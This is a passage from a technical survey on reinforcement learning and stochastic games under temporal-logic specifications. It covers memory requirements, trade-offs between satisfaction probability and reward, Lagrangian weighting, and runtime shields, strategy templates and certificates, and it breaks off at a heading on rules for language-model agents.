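If the average only has to be at least 0, the agent may need infinite memory even without an adversary or randomness. Subtract 1 from every reward in the two-state game, so that staying in A gives 0 and each trip to B lowers the total by 2. An agent that starts its trips around steps 2, 4, 8 and so on makes about 20 trips in a million steps. Its total is then about −40 and its average about −0.00004, and the average tends to 0 as the game continues. With finite memory, the agent would visit B with some fixed positive frequency, so its long-run average would be below 0.

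This effect can also occur without parity conditions. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) gives an example with two average rewards, which amounts to requiring an agent to spend at least half its time at each of two stations. If travel time counts towards neither station, a finite-memory agent that keeps switching always misses at least one target, but an agent can meet both by switching less and less often.

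In practice, a designer can avoid the problem by asking for an average above 0.99 instead of exactly 1. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018) finds a similar difference between finite and infinite memory in learning. When the designer knows the graph and a lower bound on the transition probabilities, a finite-memory learner can achieve only near-optimal average reward with high probability. An infinite-memory learner can reach the optimum almost surely by refining its estimates in ever longer episodes. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also aims for average reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best, while giving priority to the formula. It covers MDPs and formulas such as $GF\,\text{charging}$ that stay true whatever happened earlier.

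### Rewards as a budget

Average reward doesn't measure how low the running total falls, and for a battery-powered robot, never running out of energy may matter more than the average. Mayr and colleagues combine a parity condition with the requirement that the starting energy plus all rewards so far never drop below 0. In their example, turning left usually gains energy and satisfies the parity condition. However, an agent that starts at energy level $n$ and always turns left eventually falls to level 2 with probability $1/2^{n-2}$, and turning left again there is too risky.

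At level 2 the agent should turn right. The adversary then either sends it back with its energy unchanged, after only good colours, or lets it gain one unit but makes it pass a bad colour. The agent returns to the left as soon as its level is 3 or more. From level 3, the chance of ever dropping back to 2 is one half, so the agent passes the bad colour more than $k$ times with probability at most $1/2^k$. It therefore satisfies both requirements almost surely if it starts with at least 2 units.

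To follow this rule, the agent must track an energy level that can grow without limit. In some games of this type, even ones without an adversary, no finite-memory policy wins almost surely.

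## Trading satisfaction probability against reward

The hard-constraint methods accept only policies that satisfy the formula almost surely. Sometimes no such policy exists, because the adversary can always force some risk of failure. In other cases one exists but earns so little reward that the designer would rather accept a small risk. The designer then must decide how much satisfaction probability to trade for reward.

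### Five ways to state the trade-off

Suppose a delivery robot has the specification $F\,\text{goal} \wedge G\,\neg\text{danger}$ and can choose between two routes to the goal. The safe route earns a reward of 4 and never enters the danger zone. The fast route earns 10, but its worst-case probability of avoiding danger is 0.8. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected reward is $4 + 6p$ and its satisfaction probability is $1 - 0.2p$.

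| Formulation | What the designer asks for | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | the highest reward with a satisfaction probability of at least 0.95 | fast route with probability 0.25, reward 5.5 |
| Weighted sum | the highest value of reward plus $\lambda$ times satisfaction probability | fast route if $\lambda < 30$, safe route if $\lambda > 30$ |
| Lexicographic order | the highest satisfaction probability, with reward only as a tie-breaker | safe route, reward 4 |
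| Pareto front | all pairs where neither number can rise without the other falling | every mixture, from (4, 1) to (10, 0.8) |
| Minimum expected violations | the fewest visits to danger among policies that reach the goal with the highest probability | safe route, reward 4 |

The 0.95 threshold applies to the probability of success averaged over the robot's random choice of route. In 100 deliveries, about 25 use the fast route and about five of those fail, so the chance of success on that route is only 0.8. A designer who needs 0.95 on every route the robot might take, or who doesn't allow random choices, has to use the safe route.

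Under lexicographic order, even the slightest gain in satisfaction probability outweighs any amount of reward. This rules out the fast route even if it succeeds with probability 0.9999. Reward also counts only when the probabilities tie exactly. If two policies are equally reliable but a learner's estimates of their probabilities differ by $10^{-8}$, the learner picks the one with the higher estimate regardless of reward. Learning methods therefore usually accept any policy whose satisfaction probability is close enough to the maximum.

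In an MDP, a linear program can solve the threshold version. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, use one variable for each step, product state and action, equal to the probability that the agent takes that action in that state at that step. The reward and the satisfaction probability are both linear in these variables. For the two routes, the program is

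$$\max\; 4q_{\text{safe}} + 10\,q_{\text{fast}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_{\text{safe}} + q_{\text{fast}} = 1,\quad q_{\text{safe}} + 0.8\,q_{\text{fast}} \ge 0.95,$$

and its solution is $q_{\text{fast}} = 0.25$.

Their paper also covers two agents that share a reward but have separate formulas. Each agent plans for the partner behaviour that would most reduce the reward, but assumes that the partner satisfies its own formula with high probability. In the experiments, splitting the problem this way cut its size and running time by about a factor of ten and kept the reward close to optimal. But the agents move independently, so neither can affect whether the other satisfies its formula, and the guarantee doesn't extend to an adversary who tries to make an agent violate its formula.

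### Why a fixed weight misses the threshold

With weight $\lambda$, the safe route scores $4 + \lambda$ and the fast route scores $10 + 0.8\lambda$. At $\lambda = 30$, both routes and every mixture of them score 34. At any other weight, one of the two pure routes scores highest. No fixed weight therefore singles out $p = 0.25$, the best mixture that meets the threshold. The weight of 30 is still useful because it is the rate at which reward falls as the threshold rises in this example. Raising the threshold by 0.01 reduces reward by 0.3.

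Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training, raising it when the satisfaction probability is below the threshold and lowering it otherwise. Suppose each update is proportional to the gap between the probability and the threshold. Training on the fast route then raises the weight by 0.15 units, because 0.8 is 0.15 short of 0.95, and training on the safe route lowers it by 0.05. These changes balance if the learner spends three rounds on the safe route for every round on the fast one. Its policies then have the right mixture on average, but the final policy may use only one of the routes. The designer can recover the mixture by storing the policies from all rounds and drawing one at random at the start of each delivery.

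### An adversary that chooses what to damage

So far the adversary could only lower the probability of satisfying the formula. Now suppose that on the fast route it can either attack, which lowers the satisfaction probability to 0.8 but leaves the reward at 10, or tax the robot, which cuts the reward to 5 but leaves the satisfaction probability at 1.

The lowest reward on the fast route is 5 and the lowest satisfaction probability is 0.8. Combining these two worst cases in a weighted sum is too pessimistic, because no single adversary action causes both. With a weight of $\lambda = 20$ on satisfaction probability, the fast route scores 26 under an attack and 25 under a tax, so it guarantees 25, compared with 24 for the safe route. Combining the separate worst cases gives only $5 + 16 = 21$, which wrongly favors the safe route. The same error occurs for every weight between 5 and 30.

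When reward and satisfaction probability each have their own threshold, however, it is correct to compute their worst cases separately. The agent must commit to a policy that meets both thresholds against every adversary policy, so the adversary needs to break only one. The fast route therefore guarantees only a reward of 5 and a satisfaction probability of 0.8. If the robot again takes this route with probability 0.25, it still meets the 0.95 satisfaction threshold, but its guaranteed reward drops from 5.5 to 4.25.

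Trading satisfaction probability against reward is harder in games than in MDPs. In an MDP, each policy has one satisfaction probability and one reward value, and optimizing weighted sums of the two finds every corner of the Pareto front. In a game, both values also depend on the adversary's policy, so a good weighted sum no longer tells us what the agent can guarantee for each.

Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, compute the guaranteed pairs with a version of value iteration that stores a set of pairs for each state instead of a single number:

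- In an agent state, the new set contains every pair that some action guarantees, and all mixtures of such pairs.
- In an adversary state, it contains only the pairs that the agent can guarantee after every adversary action.
- In a chance state, it contains the averages of pairs from the next states, weighted by the transition probabilities.

The computation then adds each state's own reward. On the fast route, only the pairs up to (5, 0.8) remain at the adversary state, because only these are achievable under both the attack and the tax. At the start, the robot can mix (5, 0.8) with (4, 1) to get (4.25, 0.95).

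The resulting policy uses the corners of these sets as its memory. The robot starts with the target (4.25, 0.95), switches to (5, 0.8) with probability 0.25 or to (4, 1) otherwise, and then takes the matching route. Updating the memory at random keeps it small, whereas a policy that randomises only its actions may need exponentially or even infinitely many memory states.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to simulated cars on road maps of English villages, where the designer trades the probability of arriving without an accident against the quality of the roads. Their method requires a game that stops with probability one, which excludes a robot that patrols without end. When the game stops, the automaton determines whether the formula would hold if the final state repeated forever. Discounted rewards alone don't need this restriction, because discounting already acts like a small chance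 of stopping at each step. But stopping the game would also cut short the run on which the formula has to hold.

Convergence can also be slow. For a game with ten states, a smallest transition probability of 0.1, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound on the number of iterations is about $3 \times 10^{12}$.

### When neither player can commit first

With a single objective, the agent can guarantee the same value whether it or the adversary reveals its policy first, but the order can decide who wins when there are two thresholds. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the agent or the adversary controls the run. That player chooses either "work", which earns 1 but violates the formula, or "charge", which earns 0 but satisfies it. The designer requires an expected reward of at least 1/2 and a satisfaction probability of at least 1/2.

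If the agent charges with probability $a$ and the adversary with probability $b$, the satisfaction probability is $(a+b)/2$ and the expected reward is $1-(a+b)/2$. The agent meets both thresholds only if $a+b=1$. If the agent reveals $a$ first, the adversary can choose any $b$ other than $1-a$, and the agent loses. If the adversary reveals $b$ first, the agent chooses $a=1-b$ and wins. Neither player has a policy that wins against every reply, so the game is not determined.

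In this example, an agent that commits first to $a = 1/2$ can guarantee only 1/4 for both reward and satisfaction probability, while one that replies to the adversary can secure 1/2 for both. A weighted sum with equal weights would hide this difference, since the two always add up to 1. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (2021) treats the two sets of achievable pairs as a generalisation of the lower and upper value of an ordinary game.

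In *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) note that games with two objectives may not be determined and may have no optimal policy. They also prove that the agent can need both randomisation and infinite memory, even if the game always stops and every objective is to reach some target. In their example, at least a third of the runs must reach each of three separate targets, so each target's share must be exactly a third. The agent repeatedly sends some of the runs to the targets, and between these steps the adversary can end the game with a check that exposes any imbalance. Each correction for one target upsets another and requires a slightly larger correction in the next round, so the agent can never reuse an earlier distribution.

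If the agent may not randomise, whether it can meet several thresholds at once is undecidable. In the proof, the agent simulates a computer program by storing a counter value $c$ as the probability $\frac{2}{3 \cdot 2^c}$. If the agent only has to meet one of several thresholds, a deterministic memoryless policy is enough, and deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-complete.

As of February 2026, it was unknown whether an algorithm can always decide if the agent can meet given thresholds with a randomised policy. Brenguier and Forejt (2016), in *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games*, give such an algorithm for two total rewards in games that always stop, and for two discounted rewards in any turn-based game. They show that the Pareto front has finitely many corners in these cases. Value iteration only approaches the front, and its intermediate sets can have more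 and more corners even if the front has few. *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, by Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche, gives a related method for finding nearly optimal policies that keep several long-run averages above their thresholds with probability 1.

The situation is clearer if the designer only asks whether an event happens almost surely or with positive probability. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) study combinations of such conditions in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, where each event is either reaching a set of states or never leaving one.

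| How the conditions combine | Determined? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| only with "and", or only with "or" | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| with "and" and "or", all almost-sure or all above zero | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| with "and" and "or", both kinds of condition | no | NEXPTIME-hard |

PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A NEXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. For the problem in the last row, no one knows whether any algorithm solves every case.

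These lower bounds come from games with many conditions, but a designer with one formula and one reward has only two objectives. To check whether the agent can reach several targets almost surely, Graf and colleagues extend each state with a record of the targets visited so far. This makes the game at most four times as large for two targets, but about a million times for 20. Their results cover only conditions that must hold almost surely or with probability above zero, so they don't apply to the trade-off between the two routes, where the threshold is 0.95.

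### Counting violations when the formula must fail

If the adversary can push a patrolling robot into an obstacle at least once in every round, every policy violates $G\,\neg\text{obstacle}$ with probability one. No policy then meets a positive threshold on satisfaction probability, and the weighted sum and the lexicographic order rank policies by reward alone. Two policies with equal reward therefore rank equally, even if one causes one collision per round and the other causes 50.

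For such cases, Niu and Clark split the specification into a main task $\varphi_1$ and a rule that should hold at every step. The agent first maximises the worst-case probability of $\varphi_1$. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it then minimises the average cost of breaking the rule per completed cycle of the task,

$$c\,\limsup_{N\to\infty}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{B_N}{M_N} \,\middle|\, \varphi_1\right],$$

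where $c$ is the fixed cost of one violation, $B_N$ is the number of violations up to step $N$, and $M_N$ is the number of cycles completed by then. The adversary tries to make this cost as high as possible. The agent uses one policy until it reaches an accepting component and another inside it, which policy iteration improves until it stops changing.

In the case study, a drone must repeatedly visit three regions in order while an attacker tampers with its controls. Each violation of the no-obstacle rule adds 20 to the cost. The computed policy had an average cost of 23.90 per cycle, or about 1.2 violations. A policy computed as if there were no attacker had a cost of 40.52, or about two violations. The difference is a 41% reduction, although the paper gives it as 28.67%. The product had 1,600 states, and computing the policy took 36 seconds. In iterations 2 to 6, the policy had a higher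 cost than the one that ignored the attacker, so stopping the computation early would have been risky.

This lexicographic method handles a game with a real adversary, but it relies on the same reduction to accepting components that gives the wrong value for the three-state loop. An error from that reduction could make the agent rank policies wrongly on the main task, which has priority over the number of violations.

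The second step also depends on what the adversary wants. Suppose the robot can take only the fast route, where the adversary can attack or tax. An adversary that cares about the formula first always attacks, and the robot earns 10, but if the adversary may do anything, the guaranteed reward is only 5. Niu and Clark make the more cautious assumption that the adversary chooses the policy that maximises the violation cost.

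### Learning the cheapest policy that satisfies the formula

Most learning methods that combine a formula with a reward assume an MDP. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem that later work builds on, which is to find the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest satisfaction probability.

The motivating example is a network that has to deliver a packet without interference. On one path, a hacker always reads the packet but passes it on, which violates the specification. On the other, a hacker steals the packet with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone, so only this path can satisfy the specification. Suppose the designer assigns a long-run cost $R$ to received packets and $S$ to stolen ones. The average costs of the two paths are $R$ and $pS + (1-p)R$, so the second path has the lower cost only if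 $S < R$. The designer would therefore have to assign a lower cost to a stolen packet than to a received one. If the formula is imposed as a constraint instead, the costs only have to measure effort.

The learner can sample any action in any state from a simulator, and it knows a positive lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. As in the two-button problem, some prior knowledge of this kind is necessary. The method then has four steps:

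- Estimate the transition probabilities and find the components in which the agent can satisfy the formula forever.
- Find a policy with a low long-run average cost in each component.
- Find the cheapest way to reach these components without lowering the satisfaction probability.
- Join the policies together.

With high probability, the resulting policy is close to optimal in both satisfaction probability and cost. The cost is averaged only over satisfying runs, so any energy the policy wastes on failing runs is not counted. An adversary would also undermine the second step, since it could drive the agent out of a component that is safe in the MDP.

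### How large the weight has to be

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) replaces the satisfaction probability with a score $V$ that a neural network can learn. Each visit to an accepting automaton state earns a reward, discounted by the number of earlier visits rather than the time between them. The learner maximises $R + \lambda V$, where $R$ is the ordinary discounted return.

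Their theorem gives a weight that is large enough for the formula to take priority. Suppose every policy that falls short of the maximum $V$ does so by more than some gap $\varepsilon$. If the reward per step lies between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, then any policy that maximises the weighted sum also maximises $V$, provided that

$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

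This is because switching to a policy with a lower $V$ can raise the return by at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, but lowers the weighted $V$ term by more than $\lambda\varepsilon$. In the two-route example, the returns differ by at most 6 and the gap is 0.2, so the same calculation gives $6/0.2 = 30$, exactly the weight at which the choice changes. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, the weight has to exceed 10,000.

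The assumption of a positive gap is restrictive. If the robot takes the fast route with probability 0.001, its satisfaction probability is 0.9998, and smaller probabilities bring it as close to 1 as desired, so allowing such randomised policies removes the gap. Any weight above 30 still selects the safe route in this example, however. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In the two-state game with the formula $GF\,\text{B}$, every policy that leaves A with positive probability has the same $V$, so the gap is positive. But none of these policies attains the highest return, so no policy maximises the weighted sum.

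Shah and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually can't check the assumption, and they treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. In one test, an agent on a plane has to visit a red, a green and a yellow region again and again, never enter a blue one, and collect small bonuses elsewhere. The results for three of the weights were:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Accepting visits per run | Reward |
|---|---|---|
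| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 ± 4.4 |
| 300 | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 37.2 ± 9.0 |
| 400 | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 34.3 ± 7.3 |

With a weight of 200, the reward was still 69.6. The behaviour changes abruptly between 200 and 300, as it does at 30 in the route example, and raising the weight further makes little difference. In this test, completing the task reduced the reward by roughly 40%.

Even with a suitable weight, the learner may never find an accepting state, so Shah and colleagues reward partial progress through the automaton. If a path to acceptance needs three transitions, each earns 1/3. After each stretch of a run, the method picks the path on which the agent made the most progress and assigns that path's rewards. For example, an agent that has visited red and then green would get 2/3 on the three-step path but 1/2 on a two-step path that requires it to visit yellow and green at the same time, so it receives the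 rewards for the three-step path.

Without these extra rewards, an existing method collected a reward of 103.4 in the same world but never reached an accepting state. With them, the agent visited accepting states 2.0 times per run and collected 45.3. When it trained on the formula alone, it made 2.2 visits and collected 27.4, so including the reward in training raised the amount collected by about two thirds with little or no loss in task performance. In two simulated robot environments, the agent with the extra rewards averaged 1.8 and 2.6 visits, while the existing method again made none.

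Counting visits in finite runs doesn't measure the probability of satisfying the formula over an infinite run. None of these environments contains an adversary, and the moving obstacles in one of them follow a fixed circle. The method also uses limit-deterministic automata, which make early choices that an adversary could exploit.

### Budgets for violations

Another approach limits the cost of violations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add such a limit to PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. Automata monitor the run and issue a cost whenever it breaks a rule, with larger costs for more serious rules. The learner maximises reward while keeping the expected discounted cost below a budget $d$. After each update, the weight on the cost changes to

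$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big),$$

where $\hat{J}_C$ is the measured cost and $\alpha$ is a step size.

A policy can have a low expected cost and still have a low satisfaction probability. The paper's formal definition multiplies the discounted cost by $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that breaks a rule of cost 1 exactly once on every run, at step 100, has an expected cost of $0.01 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.004$. This is well within a budget of 0.02, but the policy satisfies "never break the rule" with probability zero.

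The convergence theorem is also weak. It bounds how far the training process is, on average, from a point where small changes no longer help. Part of the bound shrinks with longer training, but another part grows with the square root of the largest possible gradient and remains even if the learner's estimates are perfect. The theorem doesn't show that the final policy stays within the budget.

The experiments used three random seeds per method and don't clearly show that the temporal rules improved safety. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a strict budget gave a collision rate of 0.143 ± 0.110, compared with 0.262 ± 0.115 for ordinary PPO. Loosening the budget raised the collision rate to 0.170 and route completion from 1.3% to 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 45% lower collision rate under the strict budget, but the ranges overlap, and the same table lists 154.3 collisions for the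 strict version and 8.0 for ordinary PPO. A variant that penalised only collisions, without temporal rules, completed 26.9% of the route, though with a very wide spread. In a simpler navigation task, the two versions with LTL costs hit walls in 4.3% and 4.7% of cases, compared with 3.7% for ordinary PPO.

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) judge each run by its least safe moment, so late violations aren't discounted. They require the average score at these moments to be above a limit, but this doesn't set a threshold on the probability of staying safe. If the worst moment scores +1 on 90% of runs and −1 on the rest, the average is 0.8, which passes a limit of 0 even though one run in ten is unsafe. The reward in their method comes from the formula, so they don't measure a trade-off with a separate reward.

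Neither method trains or tests against an adversary. The collision rate of 0.143 applies to the simulator's traffic, and an opponent who chose its moves after studying the policy could make it much higher. To make these methods worst-case, a designer would have to train against an opponent that can choose whether to lower the reward or the probability of satisfying the formula, then test each quantity against the opponent that lowers it most.

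## Blocking forbidden actions while the policy runs

A policy trained with a weight or a budget for violations can still break a rule on any given run. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that could lead to a violation with an allowed one. The guarantee comes from the shield and the game graph used to build it, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

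### Safety shields

For a safety formula such as $G\,\neg\text{danger}$, the designer first computes the safe region, the states from which the adversary cannot force a violation. Suppose a robot in a hall can stay there or drive onto a ramp. On the ramp the adversary moves next, and it can push the robot back into the hall or down into a pit, which counts as danger. The computation removes the pit and then the ramp, but keeps the hall because the robot can stay there. The shield therefore blocks the action "drive onto the ramp". The ramp itself isn't dangerous, but once the robot is on it, the adversary can push it into the pit.

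The designer needs only the graph for this, as with the almost-sure winning region. If the robot could slip into the pit by chance instead of being pushed, the shield would still block the ramp, however unlikely the slip.

A safety shield allows every action used by any policy that stays safe with probability one against every adversary. A learner that trains inside the shield therefore loses only the reward it must give up to satisfy the formula.

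*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, restricts which actions a learner can take in games without chance. It calls a policy permissive if it may allow several actions at each step, every run it allows satisfies the formula, and it includes all memoryless winning policies. A maximally permissive policy includes all winning policies, even those with memory. Maximally permissive policies always exist for safety formulas, but not for all formulas. The method computes a permissive policy, removes every action that policy doesn't allow, and runs a version of minimax-Q on the remaining game to learn an unknown reward.

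In one test, two robots take turns on a grid. The learner controls one, which must never share a cell with the other and earns a reward of 1 whenever the two are diagonally adjacent. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that needs $k$ moves to reach a diagonal position can earn at most $10 \times 0.9^k$. On a four-by-four grid, the learned policy reached this limit from every starting position, so avoiding collisions did not reduce the reward. On a ten-by-ten grid with 19,440 states, computing the permissive policy took 300 seconds and learning took 772 seconds.

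### Shielding during training or afterwards

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu's learner chooses only from allowed actions. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, call this pre-shielding and contrast it with post-shielding, where the designer adds the shield to a finished policy. Pre-shielding also prevents violations while the agent is still exploring, which matters if it trains on a real machine. But if the rules change, the designer has to retrain the policy, whereas with post-shielding only the shield has to change.

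A post-shield can lose much more reward than a shield used during training, because the policy hasn't learned to work with it. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, either in four moves through a danger zone that the formula forbids or in ten moves around it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ and the detour $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A robot trained with the shield learns the detour, but one trained without it drives up to the danger zone and tries to enter. If the shield replaces each attempt with "wait", the robot stays there forever and receives nothing. Of the 0.66 lost, 0.31 comes from obeying the formula and 0.35 from adding the shield only after training.

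Training a policy with a shield and then removing the shield is also risky. Training never exposed the policy to the consequences of the blocked actions, so it may take those actions once they are allowed.

Some methods offer weaker protection during training. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, have the agent learn a model of its environment and use it to reduce the number of violations, without ruling them out. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train on recorded runs and add a penalty for breaking a formula over finite traces, but nothing blocks the finished policy's actions. They chose this approach partly because, they say, shields typically need an explicit model and can enforce only safety. The shields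 in this section that come from a game graph do need an explicit model, but Anand and colleagues' work removes the restriction to safety.

### Why blocking bad prefixes cannot enforce liveness

A safety shield blocks an action when it could make a violation unavoidable. In the two-state game with the formula $GF\,\text{B}$, staying in A earns 1 per step, and a trip to B and back earns nothing for two steps. No action in this game makes a violation unavoidable, because the agent can always go to B later. The shield therefore never intervenes, even if the policy stays in A forever and so violates the formula.

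A deadline solves this by turning the liveness formula into a safety formula. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu tested this on a three-by-three grid where the robot also had to visit one of two corners infinitely often. They added a counter for the moves since the last corner visit and required it to stay below a limit.

| Counter limit | Highest learned reward | Learning steps |
|---|---|---|
| no counter | 5.74 | 200,000 |
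| 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 830,000 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 5,340,000 |

No policy can earn more than 10. Without a counter, the permissive policy was memoryless and could not allow any loop that misses both corners, since the robot might stay in it forever. As a result, it earned at least 43% less than the reward the other versions approached. Setting the counter's limit to 20 reduced the shortfall to 1.4%, but learning took 28 times as many steps as with a limit of 4. Every limit also excludes some policies that satisfy the original formula but visit the corners less often than the limit requires.

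### Strategy templates

Strategy templates enforce liveness without a fixed deadline. ("Strategy" is another word for policy.) A template sets three kinds of local conditions on the agent's actions:

- Unsafe actions: the agent never takes them.
- Co-live actions: the agent takes them only finitely often.
- Live groups: if a run infinitely often visits states where the group has an action, the agent takes an action from the group infinitely often.

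For $G\,\neg\text{danger}$, driving onto the ramp is unsafe. For $FG\,\text{charging}$, leaving the charger is co-live. For $GF\,\text{B}$, the move from A to B is a live group by itself. The agent may stay in A for any finite time between trips, so the template covers infinitely many policies, including those that wait longer each time.

Every policy that follows a winning template satisfies the formula. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single winning policy, and algorithms exist for any parity condition, in games with or without chance. Templates leave out some winning policies because their three local conditions can't describe every way to win.

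### A shield with adjustable strength

The live-group condition still concerns infinite runs, so a shield can't wait for a violation of it. Anand and colleagues instead let the pressure on the policy grow with time. Their shield takes the policy's action probabilities $\mu(a)$ in the current state and changes them to

$$w(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a) - g\,n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a) + g\,n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

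Here $n_a$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$, and $n_H$ counts the visits to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group. The parameter $g$ sets the strength of enforcement. The shield replaces negative numbers with 0, rescales the rest to add up to 1, removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold $\theta$, and rescales again.

With $g = 0.1$, the agent can take a co-live action at most ten times, because ten uses lower the action's weight by 1. With a live group and a policy that almost never leaves A, the shielded agent stays in A with probability $1/(1+gn)$ after $n$ steps there. For $g = 0.1$, this probability is 0.5 after ten steps, and the agent stays for 4.3 steps on average before each trip to B. Its average reward is $4.3/6.3 \approx 0.68$, compared with 1 for a policy that ignores the formula. With $g = 0.001$, the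 average stay is about 40 steps and the average reward is 0.95. The average stay is roughly $\sqrt{\pi/(2g)}$ steps, so for small $g$ the lost reward is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{g}$.

The threshold makes the guarantee hold on every run. Without it, staying in A forever would have probability zero but would remain possible. With $\theta = 0.001$ and $g = 0.1$, the shield forbids staying in A after 9,990 steps in a row.

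Anand and colleagues prove that making $g$ and $\theta$ small enough keeps the discounted reward within any chosen margin of the original policy's, provided the agent can win from every state. Their result for average reward covers Büchi conditions and a restricted class of parity conditions, and it also requires that every state be reachable from every other. Otherwise even the weakest shield can reduce the average reward to 0. For example, any policy that satisfies $GF\,\text{B}$ has an average reward of 0 when the adversary can keep the run in B. The method treats chance as an adversary to guarantee the formula on every run, but these reward results are for MDPs, where no independent opponent is trying to lower the reward.

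Anand and colleagues point out that in an MDP where every state is reachable from every other, a policy that gives every action positive probability satisfies a Büchi condition almost surely, even without a shield. But the policy may visit the goal only once in a million steps. In such cases the shield mainly makes the visits more frequent.

Their experiments measured this on 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. A robot had learned to maximise average reward, ignoring a target region it was supposed to keep visiting. The researchers ran it for 100,000 steps on each grid, once with the shield and once with a simple alternative that made its actions more random. They compared runs whose average reward was within 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6 of the maximum. For a similar loss of reward, the shielded robot visited the target region much more often. The randomised robot reached it by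 accident as it wandered, and its visits stayed low at every setting.

As $g$ increased, visits became more frequent and the average reward fell, more steeply on grids where the rewards were far from the target region. The paper plots these losses but doesn't compare the method with other shields, because the software for the two most similar ones was unavailable. The second test used a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely anywhere and now had to land on a marked pad.

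The designer can change $g$ during a run, for example by raising it when a robot's battery is low. The designer can also add a new formula by merging templates, and the guarantee still holds if the agent can satisfy all the formulas together from its current state.

### Certificates for a chosen probability

Templates cover tasks that the agent can win surely or almost surely. For a lower satisfaction threshold, the shield must allow some risk but limit it. Baier and colleagues do this in their September 2026 paper by combining templates with certificates for staying in a region with probability at least $\lambda$.

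A certificate assigns each state $s$ a number $x(s)$ between 0 and 1, which is at most $1-\lambda$ at the start and exactly 1 outside the region. Inside the region, the agent must choose its action probabilities so that the expected value of $x$ at the next step is no larger than its current value, whatever the adversary does. The expected value therefore never exceeds $1-\lambda$. Since $x$ reaches 1 in every run that leaves the region, the probability of leaving is at most $1-\lambda$.

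The paper's example is a robot that maintains machines in a factory. It starts at random at one of two locations and can take a safe path to the factory or a risky one, on which it gets stuck forever with probability 0.5. Once it arrives, it must maintain the machines infinitely often. It may enter a radiation area only finitely often.

Suppose the designer requires $\lambda = 0.75$. The region contains everything except the stuck state. A suitable certificate assigns 0.25 to the start and to both locations, 1 to the stuck state and 0 to the rest. If the robot takes the risky path with probability $p$, the condition at either location is

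$$0.25 \;\ge\; p \times 0.5 \times 1,$$

so $p$ can be anything up to 0.5. Inside the region, a template makes the radiation visits co-live and puts "maintain" in a live group. A robot that follows both the certificate and the template satisfies its task with probability at least 0.75. It can decide at each location separately, for example based on whether the safe path is blocked that day.

This convenience excludes some good policies. A robot that always takes the risky path from the first location and never from the second also succeeds with probability 0.75, but it breaks the condition at the first location. A different certificate, with 0.5 at the first location and 0 at the second, would allow this policy but forbid any risk at the second. Each certificate fixes in advance how much risk the robot may take in each state, and the robot can't save unused risk for another state. Baier and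 colleagues use a linear program to choose numbers that leave the agent as much freedom as possible.

For optimal policies, the proof establishes only relative completeness. Every policy that follows an optimal certificate and its template is optimal from every state, and at least one such policy exists, but other optimal policies may not follow them. The method also needs the transition probabilities and a memoryless policy to start from. Given such a policy, it took 14 to 67 seconds on games with 10,000 to 30,000 states.

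In a test on a grid shared with a human, the starting policy had a worst-case success probability of about 0.86. At every step, each action caused a random amount of wear between 1 and 10, which the robot could measure before moving. Choosing the behaviour with the least wear among those the certificate allowed reduced total wear by 40% without lowering the guarantee, and by more when the designer accepted a lower probability. A free choice among three actions would save about as much, since the smallest of three such amounts averages 3.25 and a single one averages 5.5. The simulated human moved at random, so the wear figures are not worst-case. Baier and colleagues plan to use certificates to shield learned policies but haven't done so yet.

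### Rules for language-model agents

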